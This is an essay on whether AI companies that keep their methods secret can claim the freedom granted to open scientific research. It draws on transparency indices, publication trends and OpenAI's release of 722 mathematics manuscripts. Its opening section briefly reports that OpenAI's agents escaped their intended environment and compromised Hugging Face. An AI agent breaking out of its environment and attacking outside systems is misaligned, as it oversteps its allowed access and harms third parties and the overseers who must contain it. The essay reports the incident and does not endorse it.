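# Can secret corporate AI research claim the freedom granted to open scientific inquiry?

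## What would it mean for secret research to inherit the freedom of open research?

Freedom of research is the claim that scientists should choose their questions and methods without interference from governments, churches, funders or the public. Prussia wrote it into its constitution in 1848, and Germany's present constitution declares that "research and teaching are free", as Wilholt recounts in *Scientific Autonomy and Planned Research* (2006). Its defenders often argue that it benefits everyone else, because researchers publish their findings, other people check and criticise them, and this adds to a stock of knowledge that anyone may use. But companies that withhold their methods, data or trained models now do much of the leading research in artificial intelligence. Whether they can claim the same freedom for secret work is an open question, and it becomes pressing when outsiders say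 that the work endangers them.

In early September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The model was more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released days before. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that on the day of the announcement, the researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic, a rival company, and wrote that both firms were "gambling with our lives". In August, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI then paused parts of its development work.

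Suppose a company trains a powerful model by methods it does not disclose. People outside the company say the work endangers them, and they want someone to stop it or at least inspect it. A defender of the company answers that research must be free.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, gave a version of that answer: "Do not regulate research and development" (reported in CFA Institute, 2026). He says regulators should look at what companies deploy instead, because badly aimed rules entrench the largest firms. If he is right, this argument about competition would also apply to many trades that have nothing to do with science. Research and deployment are also harder to separate than he suggests, since agents that escape their intended environment can reach people outside the company before anyone has decided to deploy them. Anyone who bases the defense on freedom of research needs to explain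 why research has a claim to freedom that other activities lack.

### The research and the objection

Legislators have not settled what freedom of research covers. In April, The Guild (2026), a network of European research universities, complained that most EU member states have no consistent definition. The European Commission has since proposed a European Research Area Act, which includes safeguards for the freedom of scientific research (EU-LIFE, *ERA Act proposal*, 2026). The Act is still a long way from becoming law (Maassen and Palmowski, *The EU's ERA Act will protect research freedom*, 2026).

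In the dispute over AI companies, freedom of research is usefully understood as a claim to choose questions and methods without outside interference. It matters that this claim is stronger than the liberty everyone has to do anything lawful, because a company can invoke that liberty without a theory of science.

In open inquiry, researchers publish their results and methods so that others can check, criticise and use them. Proprietary research belongs to a company, which decides what, if anything, others may learn about it. The two overlap when a company publishes research it owns, so the problem is with the research it withholds.

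Standard definitions of scientific freedom do not mention a duty to publish. John Coggon, a scholar of health law, collects several in his chapter of Giordano, Coggon and Cappato's *Scientific Freedom* (2012). Mary Cheh's definition includes the freedom to report one's findings. Lewis Mainzer's covers only the scientist's discretion in decisions about research. But Coggon also discusses the philosopher Hans Jonas, who counts sharing results and evidence with the scientific community among the duties internal to science. Coggon adds that work that breaks science's internal norms is not scientific.

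Research done in secret still seems to count as science. The physicists of the Manhattan Project worked in secret on an atomic bomb, and few people would say that they were not doing physics. The definition of science therefore can't explain why the freedom of science would protect secret research less. If it does, the explanation has to come from the reasons for granting that freedom.

There is a similar doubt about whether training a commercial model counts as research. The European Union's AI law makes an exception for scientific research and development, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) suggests judging what falls under it by the scale and purpose of the work. Its examples of laboratory-scale research include "model organisms", which are models that researchers train in controlled conditions to show that some behaviour can occur. A giant training run meant to yield a product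 seems a much weaker candidate for the exception on both counts. But a run that ends in the proof of a famous theorem has clearly produced knowledge, and it is fairer to the companies to call their work research and ask what follows from that.

A third-party safety objection is a demand to stop, limit or inspect research, made by or for people who have no part in it but may be harmed by it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Senator Sanders's bill to permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and his renewed call for a pause on advanced AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, that would slow research so that superintelligence arrives no earlier than 2040 and force AI companies to be more transparent. Others ask only for inspection. Several American states have considered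 requiring outside audits, and the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat these requirements.

Popularity does not make any of these demands a safety reason. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* cites a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, but even a neutral pollster's figure would show only that many people hold the objection. Freedom of research exists partly to protect unpopular work, so an objector has to point to a danger.

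### Three strengths of protection

"Research must be free" can mean very different things, depending on how much protection the speaker has in mind.

Ordinary liberty is the weakest kind of freedom. The law permits an activity unless there is a reason to forbid it, such as a plausible danger to other people. A bakery has only this liberty, so the city may inspect its ovens, and the baker cannot object that baking has special protection.

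A presumption is stronger because anyone who wants to restrict the activity must give strong reasons. Cheh, writing about limits on research in the name of national security, asks which specific harms are at stake, whether they are grave and imminent or slight and speculative, and whether the restriction is narrowly tailored to them. Coggon accepts that test but applies it to scientists as well, since people can invoke "scientific freedom" as thoughtlessly as "national security". He concludes that the state needs strong justification to prevent research, especially when the researcher asks only to be left alone. That last point helps AI companies, which can pay for their own work and often want only for the state not to interfere.

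Presumptions of this kind already exist in law, on various grounds. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires that any restriction on the private use of computing resources for lawful purposes be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) defines this as an interest of the highest order in protecting the public that no less restrictive means could serve. The statute is based on property and free expression, and its operative sentence does not make protection conditional on publishing. Mark and Scher argue in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that, under federal law, a scheme for classifying AI research as secret would be presumptively unconstitutional. That presumption protects people who want to publish, so it does little for a company that wants to keep its research secret.

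Immunity would mean that safety reasons from outside do not count at all, and hardly any serious defender of research freedom asks for it. Wilholt (2012) remarks that "free research" makes some people think first of Galileo and others of Mengele, and he concludes that no justification of the freedom is absolute. Kinzelbach, in *The Freedom of Science and Academic Freedom*, writes that the right is not absolute in international law either, since states may limit it by law, for instance to protect the rights of others. The philosopher Stefan Gosepath, defending academic freedom for Freie Universität Berlin, grants that the search for truth does not justify every means. Heather Douglas, another of the philosophers in Coggon's survey, argues that if knowledge outranked every other value, parents would gladly hand over their children for chemical testing, because controlled experiments on humans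 may be the best way to learn what chemicals do to them.

Tim Henning's *Wissenschaftsfreiheit, Moralische Kritik und die Kosten des Irrtums* (roughly, "scientific freedom, moral criticism and the costs of error") comes closest to defending immunity from moral criticism. Henning holds that only evidence for the truth of a scientific claim should count in a debate about it, and that moral ideals are never evidence. But he accepts some moral criticism as legitimate, and his thesis concerns what scientists assert, so it doesn't apply to someone who fears a training run and isn't disputing an assertion.

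So the presumption is the protection worth arguing over, though even its value is disputed. The philosopher Sissela Bok sees no reason to treat a risk as less troubling because it comes from scientific research. If she is right, the presumption gives little protection to either open or secret research when outsiders complain of danger, so it matters less whether a company can claim it.

If she is wrong, it matters a great deal, because secrecy makes a presumption harder to rebut. An outsider can use a published experiment to try to answer Cheh's questions about how grave and how imminent the harm is. But if only the company knows how it trained the model and what the model did in testing, the outsider must meet a high standard of proof with evidence that the company holds. An unconditional presumption in favour of secret research may in practice come close to the immunity that almost nobody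 defends.

### The argument and where to resist it

Secret research would inherit the freedom of open research if a justification given for open inquiry also covered research that its owner keeps secret.

1. Research deserves a presumption in its favour only if something justifies giving it more protection than other lawful activities get.
2. What justifies the extra protection is that methods and results become public, where anyone may check, criticise and use them.
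3. The public does not get the methods and results of secret research.
4. A special protection covers only the work for which its justification holds.
5. So a company cannot claim the presumption for its secret research. It keeps the ordinary liberty of any lawful business.

Anyone who accepts the argument accepts a publicity condition: research must be open to public criticism to qualify for the special protection of research freedom. Scientists' descriptions of their own work give this condition some support. The International Science Council (2020) calls science a global public good and combines freedom and responsibility in a single principle. That is not a publicity condition, but it is hard to see how knowledge that one company keeps secret could be a public good.

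The second step is the most open to challenge. The conclusion follows only if publicity is the sole ground for the protection, or at least one that no other ground can replace, and other grounds have been proposed. Wilholt examines arguments from personal autonomy and the needs of democracy alongside the argument from the efficiency of a shared search for knowledge. Coggon draws on James Nickel, who thinks that a list of basic liberties, including thought and inquiry, association and economic liberty, can protect science without a separate right to it. None of the three alternatives to the efficiency argument obviously requires publication. But a company that relies on Nickel's argument gets only as much protection as those liberties provide, and states routinely restrict economic liberty for the sake of safety.

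A company may also deny that its work is secret in the relevant sense. It may publish its results and withhold only the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), or it may publish late. For research that universities do with industry, van Boekel, in *Comments on Resnik*, suggests delaying publication by about six months but not prohibiting it. Such a delay does little damage to the growth of knowledge, but it matters more if the objection to secrecy is about safety. If the danger lies in the training run itself, criticism that begins six months later may come too late.

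Others will say that something else, such as review by outsiders the company lets in, can replace public criticism, or that publication would do harm. In 1940 physicists, perhaps beginning with Leo Szilard, withheld nuclear results for fear that Germany would use them, and it would be perverse to tell a scientist in that position to publish or lose protection. Still, a company that cites danger as its reason for secrecy partly concedes the point to those who say the work is dangerous.

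Lawyers may object to the fourth step because legal protections often work by category. Freedom of speech covers a great deal of speech that contributes nothing to public debate, because officials who sorted the valuable from the worthless would do more harm than good. Perhaps research needs the same blanket protection. However, Wilholt (2010), in *Scientific freedom*, finds that the main arguments for freedom of research rest on critical preconditions, and that their force must be weighed against other interests in each case. The worry about officials is also weaker here, because it is easier to tell whether a company has published its methods than whether a speech is worth hearing.

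Even if the argument survives all this, it would not show that the company has done anything wrong. Keeping a method secret is lawful and often sensible, and the research may be safe. The company loses only the defence that relies on freedom of research. It can still offer evidence that its precautions work, or that the benefits are worth the risk. It can also argue, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did that September, that America cannot pause because China will not. People can judge each of these defences on its evidence.

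The objectors still have to give a reason for restricting the research. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as people intend), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. That is one expert's personal estimate, and using it to justify a permanent ban would take more argument than using it to justify an audit. Without the presumption of freedom, a legislature that wants an audit has to show that a danger is plausible and that the inspection is relevant to it, much as it would for a chemical plant. The presumption would also require it to show that nothing less intrusive would work, even though it has not been able to see the research.

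## What do AI companies publish, and what do they keep back?

Outsiders who want to judge how dangerous a company's research is have to start from what the company has made public. In the 2010s, AI companies often published a great deal. In 2017 a team at Google described the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in a paper that any rival could read and use. OpenAI broke with this custom in March 2023. Its technical report on GPT-4 gave test scores but left out the model's size and architecture, the data, the computing power and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety.

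Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, kept to the older custom for longer, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had tightened its publication rules. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one of the scientists as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that the new process tells researchers early on which work they can publish, according to the blog post *Shifting Tides* on joshuaberkowitz.us.

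Counts of papers also suggest, though weakly, that companies are retreating from publication. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and finds that the share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also finds that industry funding declined after 2020, but suggests that companies may be moving from conferences to cheaper and quicker outlets. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports some evidence that companies and universities made less AI research public in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind.

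None of these studies can measure what share of its research a company withholds, because outsiders don't know how much research it did. DeepMind could publish hundreds of papers a year and still hold back the few that matter most. Industry authors used to share code less often than academics, but since 2018 they have documented their published work more fully. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests this may be because the remaining industry papers are essentially academic work by people with academic backgrounds.

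### The Transparency Index

The most detailed measurement of corporate disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies that build large general-purpose models every year. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), checks the public record of 13 companies against 100 questions and gives a point for each adequate disclosure. Of the questions, 34 concern what went into the model, 30 the model itself and its release, and 36 its use. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

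The average score was 40.69. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Much of the fall in 2025 could come from changes to the questions, since 55 of the 100 were new, only nine stayed the same, and the researchers made some of the others harder on purpose. Better evidence that companies became less open is that some stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, gave the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also cooperated less. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with only 30% in 2025.

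The total score is also a poor guide to whether research is open, since every company earns a point for publishing its terms of use. On the 34 questions about how a company made its model, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three points each, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. The counts below are for flagship models as of May 2025, which the leading companies have since replaced.

| What the company disclosed about its flagship model | Companies (of 13) |
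|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Supplier of the computing power | 9 |
| Detailed architecture | 5 |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Weights | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safety measures work | 3 |
| Computing power used in the final training run | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Sources of licensed data | 1 |
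| Code for training and running the model | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

### What outsiders can check

The first thing a company can disclose is that a model exists. Companies use models internally before releasing them, and some are never released. The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 came from a model that the public could not use. Such an announcement at least lets outsiders know what to ask about, but they can't test the model, and the company chooses when to tell them.

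A description of the architecture and training method is more useful, especially with code, because other researchers can then repeat the method on a smaller scale and see whether it causes the problems critics expect. The leading companies rarely publish enough to allow this. Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI, Google and four others no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, and found that only about half of the companies describe the stages of training and their purposes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025. Of these, 80 came without their training code and four came with fully open-source code.

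If the questions in a test also appeared in a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model memorized the answers. No company in the index adequately disclosed this overlap, so outsiders can't tell how far to trust the capability scores that nearly every company publishes. Outsiders also can't check the data for private or dangerous material, and eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about its size, languages or subjects.

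When a company withholds how much computing power it used to train a model, outsiders can sometimes estimate the amount, for instance from the hardware. Stanford HAI relies on such estimates to show that training runs keep growing. But it says it can't fully substantiate its recent comparison of American and Chinese models, because American companies have not reported their figures directly. Wan and colleagues found that companies reveal least about the models thought to have used the most computing power.

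Late in 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published a measurement that had been internal. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the perplexity of 13 OpenAI models, a measure of how badly each model predicts text it has not seen before. Two days later, outsiders analyzed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the nonprofit evaluator METR (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). They found that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

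Within days, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out two problems with the measure in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. It covers only the first stage of training, and differences in how models divide up text make scores hard to compare. He also reported that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI itself admits that the sample of text is small. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own scores. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that AI companies rarely share this kind of data.

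This is a good example of what open criticism can do with very little information. But because OpenAI took the test text from its own codebase, outsiders can dispute what the scores mean but have to trust the company that they are accurate.

### Open weights and a reviewed paper

Outsiders learn most about a finished model when they have its weights, because they can run it without the company's permission, study its internal workings and alter it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all released the weights of their models covered by the 2025 index. The largest American companies mostly sell access instead. Stanford HAI finds that this was the most common form of release in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 notable models. Paying customers can still test these models, and many published criticisms of AI systems began that way, but they see only the version the company sells, with its safeguards in place.

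Even open weights reveal little about how a model was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of 16 notable open releases includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Alibaba scored only 26 on the transparency index and DeepSeek 32, although anyone can download their models. Mozilla also describes a fuller release, in which a Swiss public consortium published a national model with its weights, data and training code. However, that consortium had public supercomputers and no shareholders.

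DeepSeek also put one of its models through peer review, which is rare among AI companies. In September 2025 *Nature* published its paper on R1, a reasoning model whose weights had been public since January. Independent referees had questioned the authors, who responded by adding details about the training data and safety. The referees could demand explanations that an ordinary user of the weights could not. But the reviewed paper appeared eight months after the release, when people all over the world were already using R1. Peer review of this kind improves the public record without giving anyone a chance to object before the training run.

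### Tests, failures and risks

When the leading companies release a major model, they usually publish a model card or system card that summarises how they built and tested it. Outsiders can compare the scores and, if the model is on sale, try to reproduce them, but the company decides when to publish them. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card and published a simplified six-page one three weeks later. Google had promised at an international summit in 2024 to report its models' capabilities and risk assessments publicly.

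Failed experiments are the hardest item to assess, and the transparency index has no question about them. Companies sometimes publish results that embarrass them, but they decide which ones. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays researchers' claims, again from the Financial Times, that DeepMind held back work showing Google's models performing worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If that is right, DeepMind's papers would give too favourable a picture even if every sentence in them were true. Failures also matter directly to safety. If a company had tried five ways of controlling a model and four had failed, people at risk from the model would want to know.

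Companies publish less about risks than about capabilities. Wan and colleagues found that nine companies list the risks they consider and seven state thresholds at which a risk becomes too high. But only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, and only IBM released what others would need to repeat the tests. No company released what others would need to repeat its tests of safeguards against those risks, so outsiders could read that a safeguard existed, and occasionally that it worked, but could not repeat the test themselves.

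Anthropic concedes in the summary of its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that today "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." As a remedy, it offers figures on how much AI research its AI systems do, how well it oversees their actions, and how it divides its computing power. The proposal also includes outside evaluators with access to internal systems, and *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) dates it to September. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that companies increasingly share information privately, and that recent laws and voluntary commitments encourage this. A regulator may therefore learn much more about a model without other researchers learning anything new.

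### The reasons companies give

The reason companies give most plainly for withholding information is competition. Pachocki writes that publishing OpenAI's figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", and that he published them because agreeing on shared safety measures was more urgent. In 2023, OpenAI had cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding information. Among the companies that refused to take part in the transparency index, one told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy, and another said that this kind of transparency did not suit a company selling to businesses.

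Wan and colleagues name Anthropic and Google as companies that cite security to justify withholding some items. Yet both disclosed how they protect their weights from theft, where one would most expect security concerns. The researchers think companies can disclose this with little or no loss of security, so a general appeal to security doesn't explain much. A company has to say what an attacker would gain from the particular fact it withholds.

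Companies probably also have legal reasons for secrecy that they don't mention in their own explanations. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, discourage companies from describing their data. They also think that publishing risks could expose a company to claims from people it has harmed. These are inferences about motive, but they fit the pattern in the table. Companies readily publish capability scores, which help sell the product, but publish less about data and risks, where disclosure could help someone sue.

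Wan and colleagues argue that secrecy is largely a choice, since companies under similar pressures score so differently on transparency. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing how it made its model, which shows that a company can disclose these things and stay in business. This is weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, because IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, and a company with a leading model would give its rivals much more by publishing its methods.

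### Who appeals to freedom of research?

These reasons explain why a company keeps a secret, but none of them appeals to freedom of research. A company could hold all of them and still accept inspection. People make the argument from freedom instead when a government proposes to restrict AI development.

The best test is the dispute over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety plans and answer for serious failures. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) opposed the bill with arguments that any industry could make against a law it disliked. OpenAI warned in a letter that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and argued that the federal government should make such rules. NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) similarly cites innovation, California's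 economy and America's global leadership. Anthropic asked for changes and then decided that the amended bill would probably do more good than harm.

The appeals to science came mainly from other people. CalChamber (2024) records a statement of opposition signed by AI researchers at the University of California, and a letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren, who argued that most of the discoveries behind modern AI came "through open source and open science". Mozilla (2024), writing with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, two organisations that support open models, said that such models make scientific research more accessible. R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* came closest to a general defence of research. It predicted a "chilling effect", a term familiar from arguments about free speech, "on AI research and development". It also stressed that researchers who study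 the safety and inner workings of AI had relied on open models.

These arguments support protecting research that other people can use. Lofgren's point about open science is a reason to worry about a law that would stop developers from releasing their weights. It doesn't support a company that never meant to release them, and if anything it counts against the secrecy that has spread since 2023.

"Right to compute" laws like Montana's don't have this limit, because they rest on property and free expression rather than science. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that Montana was the first state to pass one. The American Legislative Exchange Council has since drafted an almost identical model bill for legislators in other states. R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* quotes Adam Thierer, a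 senior fellow there, as saying he has argued for a "freedom to innovate" for 34 years. A secretive company can claim that freedom as easily as an open one, but so can a company that does no scientific research.

Yann LeCun, who demands that governments leave research and development alone, is the clearest case of a prominent industry figure making the argument directly. He too had open work to point to, because he led AI research for years at Meta, which released the weights of its main models. The heads of research at the two most prominent closed companies have lately been asking for limits instead. Pachocki proposes common limits that developers would not cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough, and Kaplan wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. Both men could still object if a government imposed such limits by law, but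 neither treats a limit on research as wrong in itself. The people who come closest to doing so mostly have open research in mind.

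## Does the argument from open criticism survive secrecy?

People who defend freedom of research for its benefits to everyone often start from human fallibility. In a 1711 lecture that Wilholt discusses, the jurist and philosopher Nicolas Gundling called for complete freedom of teaching and research in all four university faculties. He compared the search for truth to a climb among rocks and shrubs, on which even the most careful people slip, and asked who could still reach the summit if the authorities trampled and chased away everyone who stumbled. John Stuart Mill gave the argument its best-known form in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that no person, nation or age is infallible, so anyone who suppresses an opinion may be depriving humanity of a truth.

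Wilholt applies this to the choice of research projects. Experts often misjudge which projects will be fruitful, and an approach that most of them think hopeless may prove groundbreaking. So scientists should choose their own projects, in the hope that they will try many approaches and some will succeed. The chemist Michael Polanyi went further and held that nobody can plan scientific progress, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that planners make mistakes. It is usually called the epistemic defence of research freedom, because it defends that freedom as a means to knowledge.

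But freedom alone doesn't guarantee variety. If experts agree about which approach is best, they may all choose it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher's solution relies on ambition. Under the priority rule, scientists give credit to whoever first makes a finding public, so a researcher who wants credit has to consider how many competitors are already working on the same approach.

Suppose that 100 equally good researchers all use the favoured method, and that there is an 80% chance that one of them will find the answer. Each then has a 0.8% chance of getting the credit. A researcher who switched to a rival method and worked on it alone might have only a 5% chance of success, but that is still about six times better. Some people will therefore move to the rival method even if everyone, including them, thinks it is probably wrong.

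The last part of the defence is criticism, because trying many approaches does little good unless someone finds out which of them fail. Mill thought we are entitled to act as if an opinion were true only when others have had every opportunity to disprove it.

### Which parts work in secret?

A company can try many approaches without publishing anything. It can give ten teams ten different methods and see which works best, and its rivals can do the same. In the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2012), Wilholt says that industrial research has produced many innovations even though the employer sets the topic. These innovations are evidence against the view that secret research must be unoriginal.

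Kitcher's mechanism is more vulnerable to secrecy. The researcher in the example switches because she can see that the favoured method is crowded. If companies hide what they are working on, each may choose the same method, believing that few others are using it. They may also repeat one another's failures, since a company that abandons a method has no reason to warn its competitors.

Profit can partly replace credit as a motive for research. A company that finds a better method can sell a better product without revealing the method, so investors may back an odd idea. But there isn't much profit in showing that your own product has a flaw. An academic can become famous by refuting a famous result, while an employee who refutes the claims made for the company's main model may find that the company won't publish the refutation, as some of DeepMind's researchers have complained.

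Credit doesn't always bring disclosure either. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of the spring as an anagram, which established that he had the law without revealing it, and he gave the solution two years later. The bioethicist David Resnik's *Openness versus Secrecy in Scientific Research* (2005) lists protecting priority and credit among the good reasons for secrecy. The priority rule gives scientists a reason to publish eventually, but also to say nothing until they are ready. An AI company can now get credit for a theorem while withholding the model that proved it.

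Secrecy does the most harm to researchers' ability to build on other people's results. Researchers outside Google could improve the transformer because Google had described it in a paper. If Google had only sold a translation service that used it, those researchers would have had a better translation service but would not have known how to build a better transformer.

Some criticism survives secrecy, because colleagues inside a company can criticise each other. Whether that criticism is good enough depends on how many colleagues there are, what they can see and how independently they think.

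### Whose choices does the defence protect?

Even for open research, the epistemic defence protects less than people tend to assume. Wilholt concludes that it supports "micro-autonomy", the freedom of individual researchers and small groups, because variety comes from many of them choosing separately. It gives no comparable reason to shield a whole discipline from outside decisions, because it is far from obvious that the discipline would choose more fruitful projects than well-advised outsiders. The same seems true of a company.

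Wilholt's test case was space science. Missions cost so much that only a few can ever fly, so there are few rival projects for freedom to protect, and he calls free choice by individual groups an "unrealistic fiction" there. He adds that other fields may end up in the same position as research becomes more expensive. The largest AI training runs seem to be in that position already, since a company can afford few of them and its executives decide which to start. The epistemic defence is a good reason to let one of the company's researchers try a strange idea on a small model, but a much weaker reason to leave the executives alone when they plan the largest run.

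Companies also restrict their own researchers' freedom. Managers assign projects, and at DeepMind they have reportedly held back papers. Applied consistently, the epistemic defence would protect DeepMind's scientists from their managers at least as much as it would protect the company from a legislature.

In Forschung & Lehre, Wilholt also says that the defence is most convincing for the choice of method and less so for the choice of question. This helps AI companies a little, since people who object to a training run often object to how the company does it. But he adds that the freedom can never be worth more to a political community than the knowledge it yields. He counts understanding and the pleasure of finding things out as part of that worth, along with practical use. If a company keeps its findings to itself, the community gets neither the understanding nor the pleasure. It may still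 get useful products, but many businesses provide those without any special freedom.

The argument has a further difficulty with objections about safety. Gundling and Mill were arguing against people who suppress an idea because they think it is false. Someone who objects that a company's research endangers third parties may instead fear that it will work, and saying that nobody can predict which approach is right doesn't answer that fear. The objectors and the company can both be wrong about the danger, but that is a poor reason to let the company, the only party with a financial interest in the answer, decide the matter unchecked.

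### A calculation

A small model helps to show how much outside criticism might add. All the numbers in it are made up for illustration.

Suppose a company's safety test has a flaw, and each person who reads a full account of the test has a 10% chance of noticing it. If ten employees read the account and judge independently, the chance that all ten miss the flaw is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Colleagues aren't fully independent, though, because they had the same training, use the same tools and perhaps own shares in the same company. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all ten share a blind spot that hides this flaw. The chance that they all miss it is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.35, or about 54%.

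Suppose the company now publishes the account and 60 outsiders read it, each with an independent 10% chance of noticing the flaw. The chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.18%. Multiplying this by the 54% chance that the employees all miss it gives about a 0.1% chance that nobody notices the flaw.

| Who reads the account | Chance that everyone misses the flaw |
|---|---|
| 10 independent employees | 35% |
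| 10 employees who may share a blind spot | 54% |
| 70 employees who may share a blind spot | 30% |
| 10 such employees and 60 independent outsiders | 0.1% |
| The same, but outsiders see only a summary and each has a 1% chance | 30% |
| The same, with full access, but a 10% chance that the whole field shares the blind spot | 10% |

The third row matters most for the dispute about secrecy. Even if the company hires 60 more employees of the same kind, the risk can never fall below 30%, because they all share the same blind spot. A rich company would still have this problem however much internal review it paid for.

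The last two rows show that publication achieves little if the company publishes only a summary, and that it achieves less if everyone in the field went to the same few universities and believes the same things. Sixty careful readers is also optimistic, since most papers get far fewer. The philosopher Helen Longino's criteria for effective criticism also require the people criticised to respond to it.

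The 60 readers in the calculation have to be independent of the company and see enough of the research to find the flaw, but they don't have to be members of the public. Publication is the usual way to get such readers, but it may not be the only one.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI provided a test of open criticism in October 2026, when it posted 722 manuscripts on unsolved mathematical problems. In *OpenAI maths release*, Constantin (2026) stresses the odd combination of public papers and an unreleased model, and reports that mathematicians advising the company called the work "the beginning, not the completion".

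Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each. It also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

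金融界 describes the announcement without identifying who caught the error. The site quotes a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians and tries to correct mistakes promptly. Given that statement, either an outside mathematician or an employee still checking the work could have found the wrong sign.

The dates slightly favour the idea that publication helped. One of the withdrawn manuscripts, on a problem in algebraic geometry, is dated September 18. If OpenAI had the manuscript from that date, its error lasted 18 days inside the company and about one day in public. Even if an employee found the error, the prospect of thousands of expert readers may have made people check more carefully. But this is a single error, and the timing could easily be a coincidence.

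If an outsider did find the error, the case fits the epistemic defence very well, because OpenAI published, someone criticised the work, and the company withdrew three manuscripts. Whoever found it, we can infer little from three withdrawals out of 722 about how many of the other manuscripts contain mistakes. People find the easy errors first, and nobody can read 722 papers in a day.

Giving each manuscript 60 careful readers would take 43,320 readings. A group of professional mathematicians that wants to protect the subject from AI complained that its members had not asked for this work. It called the release of so many papers at once a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop cooperating with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, reposted the statement. The epistemic defence assumes that people are willing to do the work of open criticism, usually unpaid,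 but a company can publish papers faster than they can read them.

A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so people have to check only that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Some of OpenAI's manuscripts came with proofs of this kind.

### Why a proof is easier to check than a safety claim

Readers can check a proof without knowing who or what found it, or how many earlier attempts failed. All the evidence for the theorem is on the page, and readers can see whether each step follows from earlier ones. OpenAI can therefore withhold its model and still expose its theorems to full criticism.

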